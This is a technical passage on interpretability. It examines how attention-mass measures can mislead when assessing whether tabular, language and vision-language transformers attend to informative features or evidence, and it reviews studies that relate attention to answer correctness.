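Sometimes two features predict the label together but neither does alone, as in the product data from the L2X tests. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. This is the XOR problem, where the label depends only on whether the two signs match. A list of features that individually predict the label would be empty, even though the two together determine it.

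Attention mass can be misleading here even when the list is right. A model that puts all its attention on *x*₁ has a perfect mass of 1, but if it does not use *x*₂, its accuracy is 50%. Adding up the weights makes sense for interchangeable copies, because attention to any one of them is enough. An interaction requires both features, so the smaller of the two weights is more informative than the sum. If the product is added as a third column, as Hu and Ghelichi's generator sometimes does, a model can have perfect accuracy without using either original feature.

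*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes an XOR task built from images. Each image contains a T shape and an L shape, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class both shapes are bright or both are dark, and in the other they differ. The list of important pixels covers both shapes. Clark and colleagues describe this list as equivalent to one based on statistical association with the class, but single pixels have no such association, because a pixel in the T is bright half of the time in both classes. The list is still right, because they built the task so that the two shapes together determine the class.

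In another task in *XAI-TRIS*, images of one class have a T near the top left corner, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. A model could identify the first class equally well from the T or from the empty bottom right, so a list of only the T's pixels would leave out informative ones. Clark and colleagues therefore listed both locations for every image.

In language models too, an output can depend partly on a word being absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) studied patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together activate an output feature. Most of these patterns had a distractor that drew attention away from the earlier token and weakened the output. In one case the distractor was the word "twitter". An annotator who marked only the two tokens in the pattern would miss the distractor.

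The opposite problem is a list that includes evidence the model doesn't need. Suppose a language model receives a passage about France and has to name the capital. An annotator marks the sentence that mentions Paris, but the model probably learned the answer in training, so it can answer correctly while giving that sentence little attention. Low attention would be concerning, however, if the test were meant to check whether the model answers from the passage. Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reached its answers. For example, Asadi and colleagues tested vision models without images, but the models' accuracy doesn't show whether they knew the answers or exploited flaws in the questions.

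A model can also ignore some of the listed features because the list contains more than it needs. Clark and colleagues write that a model which uses only some of the listed pixels "must be considered equally correct". One of their measures is therefore the same as relevance mass accuracy. Unlike top-k share, it doesn't penalise a model for ignoring part of the list.

### Repairing the list

An analyst can group interchangeable features, add up the attention within each group and check that every necessary group gets some. In the example with copies, each informative feature and its copy together get 0.48, so the score no longer depends on how the head divides attention between them.

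Someone has to decide which features are interchangeable, and simple correlations don't always identify them. For example, a feature distributed symmetrically around zero has zero correlation with its own square. A product of two features doesn't fully belong to either feature's group. Larger groups also have a higher chance level, which is about 25% for 130 features out of 512. A group score doesn't show which member the model attended to, which matters if one is an applicant's income and another is a postcode that the bank isn't allowed to use.

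Arras and colleagues used several nested masks as targets for the harder questions in their heatmap test, because they saw no unique way to define the relevant objects. One question refers to a small brown sphere and to other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. The second adds the other small objects, and the third adds every shiny object that comes up in working out the answer. The fourth covers all objects in the picture. Hu and Ghelichi's two targets are a simpler version of this.

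Comparing the scores shows where attention goes when it falls outside the narrowest list. But attention mass never falls as a list grows, so an analyst who chooses a list after seeing the results can almost always find one that gives a favorable score. The analyst should fix the lists in advance and compare each score with its own chance level.

An analyst can list features by conditional relevance, which is whether a feature adds information about the label once the other features are known, rather than by whether it predicts the label alone. This correctly includes suppressors and interacting features, but it leaves out informative features that are copies of each other, because neither adds information once the other is known.

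| Feature | Predicts the label alone? | Adds information to all the others? | Does a perfect model need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ in the suppressor example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *x*₂ in the suppressor example | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either feature in XOR | No | Yes | Yes |
| An informative feature with an exact copy | Yes | No | Only one of the two |
| A noise feature | No | No | No |

If two columns are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both drop off the list. To avoid this, the analyst can list a feature if it adds information to *some* subset of the others. This means checking up to 128 subsets for one feature out of eight, and up to 2⁵¹¹ for one out of 512, which is too many to check. Conditional relationships are also harder to estimate than simple ones. Wilming and colleagues note that the creators of SHAP proposed using conditional expectations but,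 to save computation, replaced them with a version that treats features as independent.

For planted data, the experimenter knows the equations that generate the label and features, and can derive from them which features the best possible model would use. These can include features that don't contain the signal. In the suppressor example, *s* appears only in *x*₁, but solving the equations for *y* gives *x*₁ − *x*₂, so both features belong on the list.

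This method is the most reliable when there is one best model, but there can be many when features have substitutes. If each of two informative features had 64 perfect substitutes, 65 × 65, or 4,225, pairs would each contain the whole signal. The experimenter would then have to combine the equation with group scores. The method also works only for data whose equation is known. Haufe and colleagues recommend using such data to find failures, but caution that it can only partially validate a method, because no set of synthetic examples covers everything that happens in real data.

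## Observation: which attention weights are counted

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the analyst reduces its attention weights to one distribution over columns, even when the list of informative features is correct. The analyst has to match tokens to columns, choose which source tokens, layers, heads and rows to average over, and decide whether attention on other tokens counts towards the total.

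### From tokens back to columns

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN v2 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* and found that encoding features in groups could work better than encoding them one by one. Their default network puts two features of a row into each token. Hu and Ghelichi needed one token per feature, so they used a different version of the network, and their results may not hold for the default one.

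Suppose the default grouping turns the eight-column table into four tokens of two columns each, and any token with an informative feature scores 3.30 above the others. If both informative features share a token, that token gets 0.90 of the attention. If each is paired with a noise feature instead, the two tokens together get 0.96, but the weights don't show which column in each token attracted the attention. Splitting each token's weight equally between its two columns gives an attention mass of 0.48.

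Newer versions of TabPFN make the matching harder. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes TabPFN-2.5 as using one token for every three features. TabPFN-3 groups each feature with two neighbours, so every feature enters three tokens. It then compresses each row into a single vector, and its later layers contain no feature tokens. Hu and Ghelichi's measurements of feature attention in the last layer therefore can't be repeated on this model.

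TabPFN also adds features to a table before it enters the network. Some of Hollmann and colleagues' default settings add a transformed copy of every feature. Others add features from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which are weighted sums of the columns that capture as much of the table's variation as possible. The software also adds a fingerprint, a number that identifies each row so that the network can tell duplicate rows apart. According to Prior Labs' current documentation, *Preprocessing*, the number of SVD features can be up to half the number of input features. An eight-column table could therefore enter the network as 21 features: eight originals, eight copies, four SVD features and a fingerprint.

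The copies alone can halve the attention mass. Suppose each of the eight columns has a copy, and the informative features and their copies score 3.30 above the rest. The original informative pair then gets 0.45 of the attention. If the analyst discards the copies' weights and rescales the others to sum to 1, the pair gets 0.90, and the attention ratio rises from 5.7 to 27. An SVD feature is harder to handle because it mixes informative and noise columns and so belongs to neither group.

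These additions can also depend on the width of the table. Under an automatic setting that Prior Labs describe, TabPFN adds copies only if the table has fewer than 500 features and uses no more than half of the feature budget. With a budget of 500, a table with 128 columns is expanded to 256 features and a table with 256 columns gets no copies, so in both cases attention is divided among 256 features, plus any SVD features and the fingerprint.

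Text columns can distort the chance level because TabPFN-3.5 turns each one into as many as 30 numeric features. In a table with seven numeric columns and one text column, uniform attention over the resulting 37 features gives the text column 81% of the attention, so the chance level must be based on the number of tokens rather than columns.

Hu and Ghelichi don't fully explain how they matched tokens to columns. They say they used one feature per token, but don't mention transformed copies, SVD features or the fingerprint. Their heatmaps show only the original features and the label. They may have turned off these additions, or removed the extra tokens before plotting. If they removed the extra tokens, their figures also depend on whether they rescaled the remaining weights.

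TabPFN normally averages the predictions of several runs, called ensemble members, and shuffles the columns differently for each one. If an analyst averages attention by position without undoing the shuffles, the first two positions have an expected mass of 0.25 in an eight-column table, even if the informative pair receives 0.90 in every member. Hu and Ghelichi avoided this problem by using a single member and turning off shuffling. Their attention weights therefore describe one member, whereas users normally get the prediction of a whole ensemble.

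### Attention that cannot reach the prediction

Because TabPFN v2 makes its prediction from the final vector of the test row's label token, as Ye, Liu and Chao explain in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025), other tokens affect the prediction only if their information reaches that token. According to Hollmann and colleagues, each of the network's blocks applies feature attention first, then row attention, and then a small network that processes each token separately. Working backwards through the last block shows which attention weights can still matter:

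1. The small network doesn't move information between tokens, so only its output for the test row's label token matters.
2. Row attention comes just before it and brings that token information from the training rows' label tokens.
3. Feature attention comes first, so it matters only where it updates a label token, either in the test row or in a training row.

In the last block, attention weights with feature tokens as queries only update feature tokens, which the network never uses again, so changing those weights would not change the prediction.

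Gupta and colleagues describe the opposite order, with row attention before feature attention. The table compares the two orders, but Hollmann and colleagues' description is more authoritative because they designed the network.

| Source of feature attention in the last block | Can it affect the prediction if feature attention comes first? | Can it affect the prediction if row attention comes first? |
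|---|---|---|
| Label token of the test row | Yes | Yes |
| Label tokens of training rows | Yes, through row attention | No |
| Feature tokens in any row | No | No |

Feature tokens have no effect under either order, but they dominate an average over all source tokens. With eight columns, they make up eight of the nine sources. If the label token gives 0.95 of its attention to the informative pair and each feature token gives the pair 0.30, the average mass is 0.37. With 512 columns, the label token is one of 513 sources, so changing its attention mass from 0 to 1 would raise the average by only 0.002.

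This could undermine the main result of the width test. Hu and Ghelichi report attention ratios for layer 12, the last block, but don't say which source tokens they averaged over. Their heatmaps show attention from all features and the label. If the ratios average over all of those tokens, the drop in attention mass from 0.94 to 0.40 shows almost nothing about the attention that can affect the prediction. The label token's attention might have stayed almost entirely on the informative pair, which would help explain why AUC did not fall.

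Kolberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the label token as the source. But they averaged over all layers, and in earlier layers the feature tokens' attention also matters, because the label token can collect information about income from another column's token.

Measures of feature attention also leave out attention between rows, which may be where TabPFN v2 forms most of its prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that row attention becomes very sharp in the tenth of the twelve blocks, where the most attended training row gets an average weight of 0.925. A vote among the training labels, weighted by this attention, correlated at 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Replacing the attention with equal weights cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49.

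If the prediction largely forms in the tenth block, the last block's feature attention comes too late to be a good guide to which features produced the prediction. However, Biloš and colleagues note that later parts of the network may still contribute when there are many classes.

### What averaging hides

Averaging over heads can make a model that separates signal from noise appear to attend more to the noise. In the table, head A specialises in the informative pair and head B gives nearly all its attention to one noise feature.

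| | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each informative feature | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| One noise feature | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other five noise features | 0.017 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| Attention mass | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

In the average, the noise feature ranks first and the attention mass is 0.46. If head B's value vectors are close to zero, head A contributes nearly all of the output and the average is misleading.

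Reporting each head's mass separately would reveal head A. The best of 72 heads can score well by chance, so an analyst can select the head on one set of tables and measure its mass on another.

Averaging attention over rows can hide features that matter only in some rows, as in the switching data from the L2X tests. Suppose a lender's model uses income for employed applicants and business profit for the self-employed, who make up 5% of the rows. The table also has six noise columns, one of which gets some attention in every row.

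| | Employed (95% of rows) | Self-employed (5% of rows) | Average over rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Business profit | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Random column | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Each of the other five columns | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On average, business profit gets less attention than the random column, and the top-2 share is only 0.5. Yet in every row, the model gives the most attention to the feature it needs. Ranking the features in each row before averaging would show this, if the analyst knows which feature matters in which row.

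### Share of all attention or of one input type

Attention mass also depends on whether the analyst divides by the total attention on all tokens or only on tokens of one type, such as features. The table gives an example with two layers of a model.

| | Label token | Informative pair | Noise features | Pair's share of all attention | Pair's share of feature attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
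| Late layer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The informative pair's mass quadruples between the two layers as a share of all attention, but falls slightly as a share of feature attention. The model has shifted attention from the label to the features without getting better at distinguishing informative features from noise. Hu and Ghelichi's heatmaps also show most attention on the label token at layer 3, so some of the later rise in attention on the informative pair may come from the same kind of shift.

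The two shares are related by a simple product:

$$\text{share of all attention} = \text{share on the input type} \times \text{share within the type}$$

Suppose a model that reads text and images puts 5% of its attention on an image, and 60% of that on the region with the answer. The region gets only 3% of all attention, even though it gets most of the attention on the image. Reporting the 5% and the 60% separately shows whether a low total comes from little attention to the image overall or from attention to the wrong part of it.

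Hu and Ghelichi define the informative attention proportion as a fraction of total attention, but they don't say whether the total includes the label token. The masses in the earlier tables come from their attention ratios, which leave out the label token, so those masses are shares of the attention given to features. If the label token received 20% of the attention in the 512-column table, the informative pair's mass of 0.40 would be only 0.32 of all attention.

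The formula for KL divergence is valid only if the weights sum to 1. If the label token gets 0.80 and the eight features share the remaining 0.20 equally, leaving out the label without rescaling the feature weights gives a "KL from uniform" of −0.32. Rescaling them gives 0, the correct value for even attention. A negative value is easy to recognise as a mistake, but the same mistake can also produce a plausible positive number.

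### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, get a lot of attention even though they carry little information for the task. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and defines a sink by the mismatch between its high attention and its small contribution, so a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces each source token's weights to sum to 1, so a head has to put that token's attention somewhere even when there is nothing useful to attend to. In most language models, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. Su and colleagues cite a measurement in which the first token had the highest attention in 98% of heads in widely used language models. In image models, sinks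 tend to be patches of plain background.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, examined what produces sinks. They trained small models to find a value in a text and report it at the end. Models that also had to predict every next token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention on average, compared with 4.9% for models of the same design that only had to give the final answer. This supports the softmax explanation, because predicting every token creates many positions with little useful to read.

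Rizwan and colleagues measured only texts of up to 768 tokens, despite the title, and used models with about a million parameters. They have not yet run the planned million-token test. Results varied a lot between training runs. In three runs of the model that predicted every token, the first token's share was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so a single trained model would be weak evidence about its architecture.

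Averages also need a breakdown by layer. In the model that gave the first token 31.6% of its attention on average, the worst layer gave it 63.3%. When the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the average fell to 12.6%, but the first token's attention rose from about 30 to 97 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. The share and the ratio moved in opposite directions, as they do for informative features in a wide table.

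Sinks can greatly affect attention measures. Suppose a sink takes 0.6 of a head's attention, and the head divides the rest among eight features as in the running example. Each informative feature then gets 0.18, and the six noise features share the remaining 0.04.

| Measure | Sink counted as an uninformative input | Sink removed and weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.36 | 0.90 |
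| Attention ratio | 2.0 | 27 |
| KL from uniform | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| KL from target, floor 10⁻⁶ | 7.97 | 0.88 |
| Mean rank among the features | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the sink multiplies every feature's weight by 2.5, so the order of the features stays the same. KL from uniform is slightly higher with the sink because it increases with concentration on any token. If the analyst ranks the sink along with the features, the sink ranks first and the informative pair's mean rank becomes 1.5.

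With several heads, the result depends on whether the analyst rescales before or after averaging. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its attention on a sink, 0.09 on the informative pair and 0.01 on noise, while another has no sink and puts 0.25 on the pair and 0.75 on noise. Rescaling each head first gives an average mass of 0.58 on the pair. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.31, because the head with the large sink puts little attention on features and so has less weight in the average.

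Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Rizwan and colleagues cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which adding a gate to the attention output cut the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without using a sink. If half of the remaining attention falls on relevant words in both models, the attention mass on those words is 0.27 without the gate and 0.48 with it. The model with the gate looks far more focused, even though both models divide the remaining attention in the same way.

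There is no standard way to decide which tokens are sinks. Su and colleagues describe one criterion that requires a token to receive many times the average attention, such as 1,000 times. No token in a 512-column table could meet that threshold, because a token that received all the attention would get only about 513 times the average.

A large attention weight on TabPFN's label token isn't enough to identify the token as a sink. The token contains the known answer in training rows, so attention to it there can be useful, but in test rows it starts as a placeholder and gains information only as the network runs. Hu and Ghelichi averaged over rows and don't say whether they included training rows, test rows or both, so readers can't tell from their heatmap whether the label token acts as a sink.

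Even true sinks may be useful. Su and colleagues describe theories in which a sink lets a head leave a token nearly unchanged, or acts as a constant term added to the model's calculations. Rizwan and colleagues mention another theory, that the model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. If so, excluding the sink from the count could hide an indirect route from the informative features to the output.

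Language models that have learned to use sinks can depend on them heavily. Rizwan and colleagues describe an experiment in which discarding the first few tokens from a model's memory raised its prediction error by orders of magnitude, and keeping four of them restored its performance. But their own models found the hidden value about equally often with a large sink (32.0%) and with almost none (33.3%). Both results are close to the 25% expected from picking a value in the text at random, so they are weak evidence that sinks are unnecessary.

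### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Value-weighted attention measures how much each token adds to a head's output, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which tokens are sinks. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$c_j = \frac{a_j\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert}{\sum_m a_m\,\lVert W_O v_m\rVert}$$

Here *v*_j is the token's value vector, and *W*_O is the learned matrix that converts the head's output into an update to the source token. The measure is therefore small for tokens with large attention weights but near-zero value vectors, such as BERT's separator tokens. Su and colleagues show a similar pattern for background patches in an image model.

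In the sink example, suppose the sink's vector has length 0.05 after this conversion and each feature's vector has length 1. The sink then contributes 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, the informative pair 0.36 and the noise features 0.04. As shares of the total, these are 7%, 84% and 9%. The informative pair's share rises from 36% to 84% without anyone having to decide to exclude the sink.

However, adding up lengths ignores direction. Suppose two informative features each get a weight of 0.3 and two noise features each get 0.2, all with vectors of length 1. If the two noise vectors point in opposite directions, they cancel and have no effect on the head's output, but value-weighted attention still assigns 40% to noise.

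The shares also don't show how large the update is. A transformer adds a head's output to the source token's existing vector. An informative feature might supply 84% of an update that barely changes the token, while another head makes a much larger update. To compare heads, the analyst should keep the original lengths instead of rescaling each head's total to 1. Even then, a large update matters only if later layers use it.

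In TabPFN-3's final classification step, the attention weights directly show how much each training row contributes to the prediction. According to Prior Labs, this step calculates class probabilities as an attention-weighted average of the training labels, so a row with 20% of the averaged attention contributes 20 percentage points to the probability of its class. But the weights don't show which features made the rows similar.

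### The cost of extracting the weights

FlashAttention, the fast method that TabPFN v2 normally uses, processes the tokens in blocks, keeps running totals and returns only the weighted sum of the value vectors. To get the attention weights, an analyst has to use a slower method or calculate them from the queries and keys in a separate step.

Storing all the attention weights would take far more memory than running the optimised model. At the upper end of TabPFN v2's intended range, a table has 10,000 rows and 500 features. Hollmann and colleagues report that the optimised model needs less than 1,000 bytes per cell, or under 5 gigabytes for this table. With one token per feature, storing all feature-attention weights for 72 heads at two bytes per weight would take about 360 gigabytes, and the row-attention weights would take about another 7,200 gigabytes.

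An analyst can reduce the 360 gigabytes to about 0.7 by storing only the label token's feature attention, which includes every feature-attention weight in the last block that can affect the prediction. For earlier blocks, the analyst can process a few rows at a time, add their weights to a running average and discard them. Averaging loses the differences between rows unless the analyst calculates the measures for each row first.

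Some newer models have layers with no attention weights to extract. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a language model in which 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of giving each earlier token a weight, so any average of the model's softmax attention covers only the other 24 layers.

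## Observation: does attention on annotated evidence go with correct answers?

If attention on the relevant inputs matters for a model's answers, correct answers should tend to come with more of it than wrong ones. Hu and Ghelichi's tables are a poor test of this, because TabPFN's accuracy stayed high while its attention mass fell by more than half. Language models are better suited to the test because they make more mistakes on the tasks researchers give them. Researchers mark the words or image regions that contain the answer, measure the model's attention on them, and compare it with correctness on each question. Some studies found a strong link, others found almost none, and one found the opposite of what most people would expect.

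### Finding a number in a long text

The strongest link comes from a task where the model only has to find and repeat a number. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence giving "the secret code of the river" in a longer text and asked five small language models for the code. The rest of the text was either neutral material, such as random words, or competing sentences of the same form. Most competing sentences gave the code of something else, but some gave a different code for the river.

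Liu measures failure by the loss, which is the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct number becomes when text surrounds the sentence. A loss of 0.69 means the number's probability halved. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32,000 tokens of text, the median loss was 0.004 with neutral numbers and 4.76 with competing sentences, which made the correct number about 117 times less likely.

Contradictions caused most of the loss in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with competing sentences, accuracy was 97–100% when no sentence contradicted the evidence and 25–52% when at least one did.

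Liu picked the eight heads that gave the evidence the most attention when nothing surrounded it. In every trial, Liu added up each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the evidence, then averaged the eight sums. This is attention mass with one source token and a few selected heads, and any attention sink stays in the denominator. Liu chose the heads by their attention, not by how well they predicted correct answers, so the selection itself doesn't create a link between attention and correct answers.

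The table shows R², the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit explains, for texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The first predictor is the logarithm of 1/*M*, which rises by 0.69 each time the attention mass *M* halves.

| Model | Trials | R², log of inverse attention mass | R², log of text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
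| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Attention mass explains 35–58% of the variation in these 126,473 trials, and length explains 2–8%. The longest texts were only four times as long as the shortest, which limited how much variation length could explain. But the pattern was similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention mass explained about a third of the variation on two models and length explained 2–3%.

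The relationship between attention mass and accuracy loss is only roughly linear. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the accuracy loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Without surrounding text, the five models had masses of 0.51 to 0.77, so Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of its attention on the evidence without harm. Comparing trials with masses of 0.70 and 0.50 would show almost no difference in accuracy. Other models have different thresholds, so 0.35 is not a general standard for enough attention.

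The relation depends mainly on the contradictions. In texts without any, attention mass explained only 2–10% of the variation in loss, partly because the loss on these texts was so low that it hardly varied.

The contradictions also make the task partly unanswerable, because when two sentences give different codes for the river in the same wording, nothing in the text shows which is correct. A model that gave both codes equal probability would have a loss of 0.69. The average text of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 contradictions, so equal probabilities would give a loss of about 3.9, not far below the median of 4.76 that Liu measured.

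In such a text, the model has to copy its answer, a number, from one of the sentences, so attending to one sentence rather than another is close to choosing an answer. This would explain why attention mass predicts the loss so well. It also fits Liu's finding that the number of contradictions adds at most 0.04 to R² once attention mass is known.

Liu never changed the attention on the evidence and describes the results as predictive, not causal. Liu did hide neutral text from attention while leaving the other tokens at their original positions. This lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, although the same text did not lower accuracy when it was visible. If the scores stay the same, removing other tokens from the softmax can only raise the evidence's share of attention, so dilution can't explain the drop. Liu suggests that the model fails because its training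 never included such long gaps between positions.

### Sharp attention on images

People often trust a vision-language model's answer to a question about an image more when the model's attention map shows one small bright area. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this trust is justified, using a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. The tests used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL) and 3,090 questions, most of which asked whether an object was in the picture, how many objects there were or how they were arranged.

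For each layer, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the image patches over all heads and rescaled it to sum to 1. They then measured its sharpness in two ways, using entropy and fragmentation. Entropy is low when a few patches get most of the attention. To calculate fragmentation, they kept only the most attended patches, up to 30% of the total attention, counted the separate areas these formed and subtracted one, so a single area has a fragmentation of 0.

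The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for fragmentation. The 95% confidence intervals exclude correlations stronger than 0.05 in either direction, so neither measure could explain more than about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

Like KL from uniform, neither measure depends on where the relevant region is. The result is evidence against trusting a sharp attention map, but it doesn't show whether attention mass on the *right* region correlates with correct answers.

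Sharp attention may also help with some questions and hurt with others. Mann and colleagues found ideal-looking attention in about 15% of LLaVA's sampled errors and scattered attention in about 22% of its correct answers. The correct answers with scattered attention were mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. If sharp attention raised accuracy from 60% to 80% on questions about objects and lowered it from 80% to 60% on an equal number of questions about scenes, the overall correlation would be zero.

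Fragmentation has the same problem on counting questions. In one picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate areas, as it should, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. When a question is about an object that isn't in the picture, there is no correct region to focus on.

The attention maps contained some information about correctness that entropy and fragmentation don't capture. Mann and colleagues trained a small network on the complete maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA to predict whether answers about the presence of objects were correct, and it reached an AUC of 0.725. Entropy and fragmentation scored about 0.50, which is chance. A classifier that used the model's hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next, reached 0.956.

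Mann and colleagues also masked the most attended 30% of the patches. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. This drop is compatible with correlations near zero, since a model may need those patches for both its correct and incorrect answers. But it doesn't show that the most attended patches matter more than others, because Mann and colleagues don't report accuracy with a random 30% of the patches masked.

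### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention on the part of the image that contains the evidence. They used VisualCOT, a collection of questions about images in which people had drawn boxes around that evidence. Many of the questions require the model to read something, such as a figure on a receipt or a word on a sign.

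Their measure is relative attention per token, the average attention that each token in a region gets divided by the average over the whole input. For a region of *k* tokens in an input of *n* tokens, with attention mass *M* on the region, it is

$$\text{relative attention per token} = \frac{M/k}{1/n} = \frac{M}{k/n}$$

This is the attention mass divided by its chance level. It differs slightly from the attention ratio, which compares the region with the *other* tokens, but both can be high even when the region gets little of the total attention.

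In several families of vision-language models, the deeper layers gave more attention per token to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. In one example, a model attended to the right part of a picture but wrongly linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

Attention on the evidence is therefore not enough for a correct answer, but it may still be related to correctness. If deeper layers gave evidence tokens five times the average attention in correct answers and four times in wrong ones, they would give the evidence more than average attention in both cases, and attention would still correlate with correctness.

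A model's prior knowledge can override the evidence in an image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17% accuracy on counting in the altered ones. About 76% of their answers gave the familiar number. These figures don't measure attention, but they show how a model could attend to the right object and still give the familiar answer.

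In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues also used the attention maps to darken the parts of the image that received little attention, then asked the question again. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points on eight models. They take the gain as a sign that the models had found the evidence without making full use of it.

For four of the eight models, however, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting them from the original models caused memory problems. One of these four, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain. That gain shows that highlighting helps LLaVA-NeXT, but not that LLaVA-NeXT had already found the evidence. The new prompt also told the models to use only words from the picture, which could itself produce more exact matches.

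In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, to separate finding an object from recognising its properties. They compared attention with a second signal from the image tokens' vectors. A model normally turns its final vector into a ranking of possible next words. They applied the same step to the image tokens in every layer and checked whether, for a yellow car, "yellow" ranked above "red" and "blue".

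They trained simple classifiers on each signal. The location classifiers were trained to distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image, and the property classifiers to detect whether the object had a given colour, material or shape. The table gives the classifiers' AUCs.

| What the classifier had to detect | Attention, LLaVA | Word ranks, LLaVA | Attention, Qwen | Word ranks, Qwen |
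|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's location | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Attention was the better signal of an object's location but the worse one of its attributes. To answer that a traffic light is red, a model must both find the light and recognise its colour. High attention mass on the light would therefore show only that the model had found it.

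Veikherman and colleagues used attention to judge whether a model had located the object, and word ranks to judge whether it had encoded the property. They estimated that LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%. Their lower bounds, 77.5% and 61.0%, depend on an assumption about how the classifiers respond when noise hides the object. If these estimates are right, most of the errors arose after the model had found the object and encoded the property.

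### KL divergence as a predictor of errors

Predicting errors from attention does not require a list of relevant inputs. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) used the KL divergence of attention from uniform to detect false answers from three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over all the tokens in the answer, then trained a logistic regression on labelled answers to select and weight the heads.

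The detector's AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, reasoning over several passages and school mathematics. It did far better than the entropy of image attention did in Mann and colleagues' study, although KL from uniform is ln *n* minus the entropy. The main difference is that van Dijk kept the heads separate and let the regression weight some positively and others negatively.

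The most extreme concentrations of attention occurred more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, and van Dijk suggests that the model may then be focusing confidently on misleading tokens. No single head detects errors. None was selected on all four sets of questions, and removing the 50 most influential heads did not lower the AUC on the general-knowledge questions.

Text length may contribute to the result. The maximum KL divergence from uniform is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so if a head always puts all its attention on one token, its divergence depends only on length. In van Dijk's check on one model, answer length had an AUC of 0.36, which means that shorter answers were correct more often. Reversing the prediction gives 0.64. The detector scored about 0.84 on the same model and question set, so length can't fully explain the result. Testing how much the detector improves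 on length alone would show how much length contributes.

The detector may also recognise difficult questions. Attention within the prompt, before the model began its answer, gave an AUC of 0.77. The general-knowledge questions come without a passage, so attention can't fall on evidence in the text. A high AUC on these questions shows that attention patterns can predict errors, but not whether the model attends to relevant inputs.

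In an older study, *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) compared attention with human gaze. They recorded the eye movements of 23 people who read 32 short film plots and answered questions about them. They compared these readers with three kinds of neural network: recurrent networks (LSTMs), convolutional networks (CNNs) and XLNet, a transformer. For each plot, they calculated the KL divergence from the human gaze distribution to the average attention of nine networks of one kind. They then correlated the rank of this divergence with the number of those networks that answered correctly.

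| Type of network | Accuracy on the full validation set | Rank correlation between divergence and correct networks |
|---|---|---|
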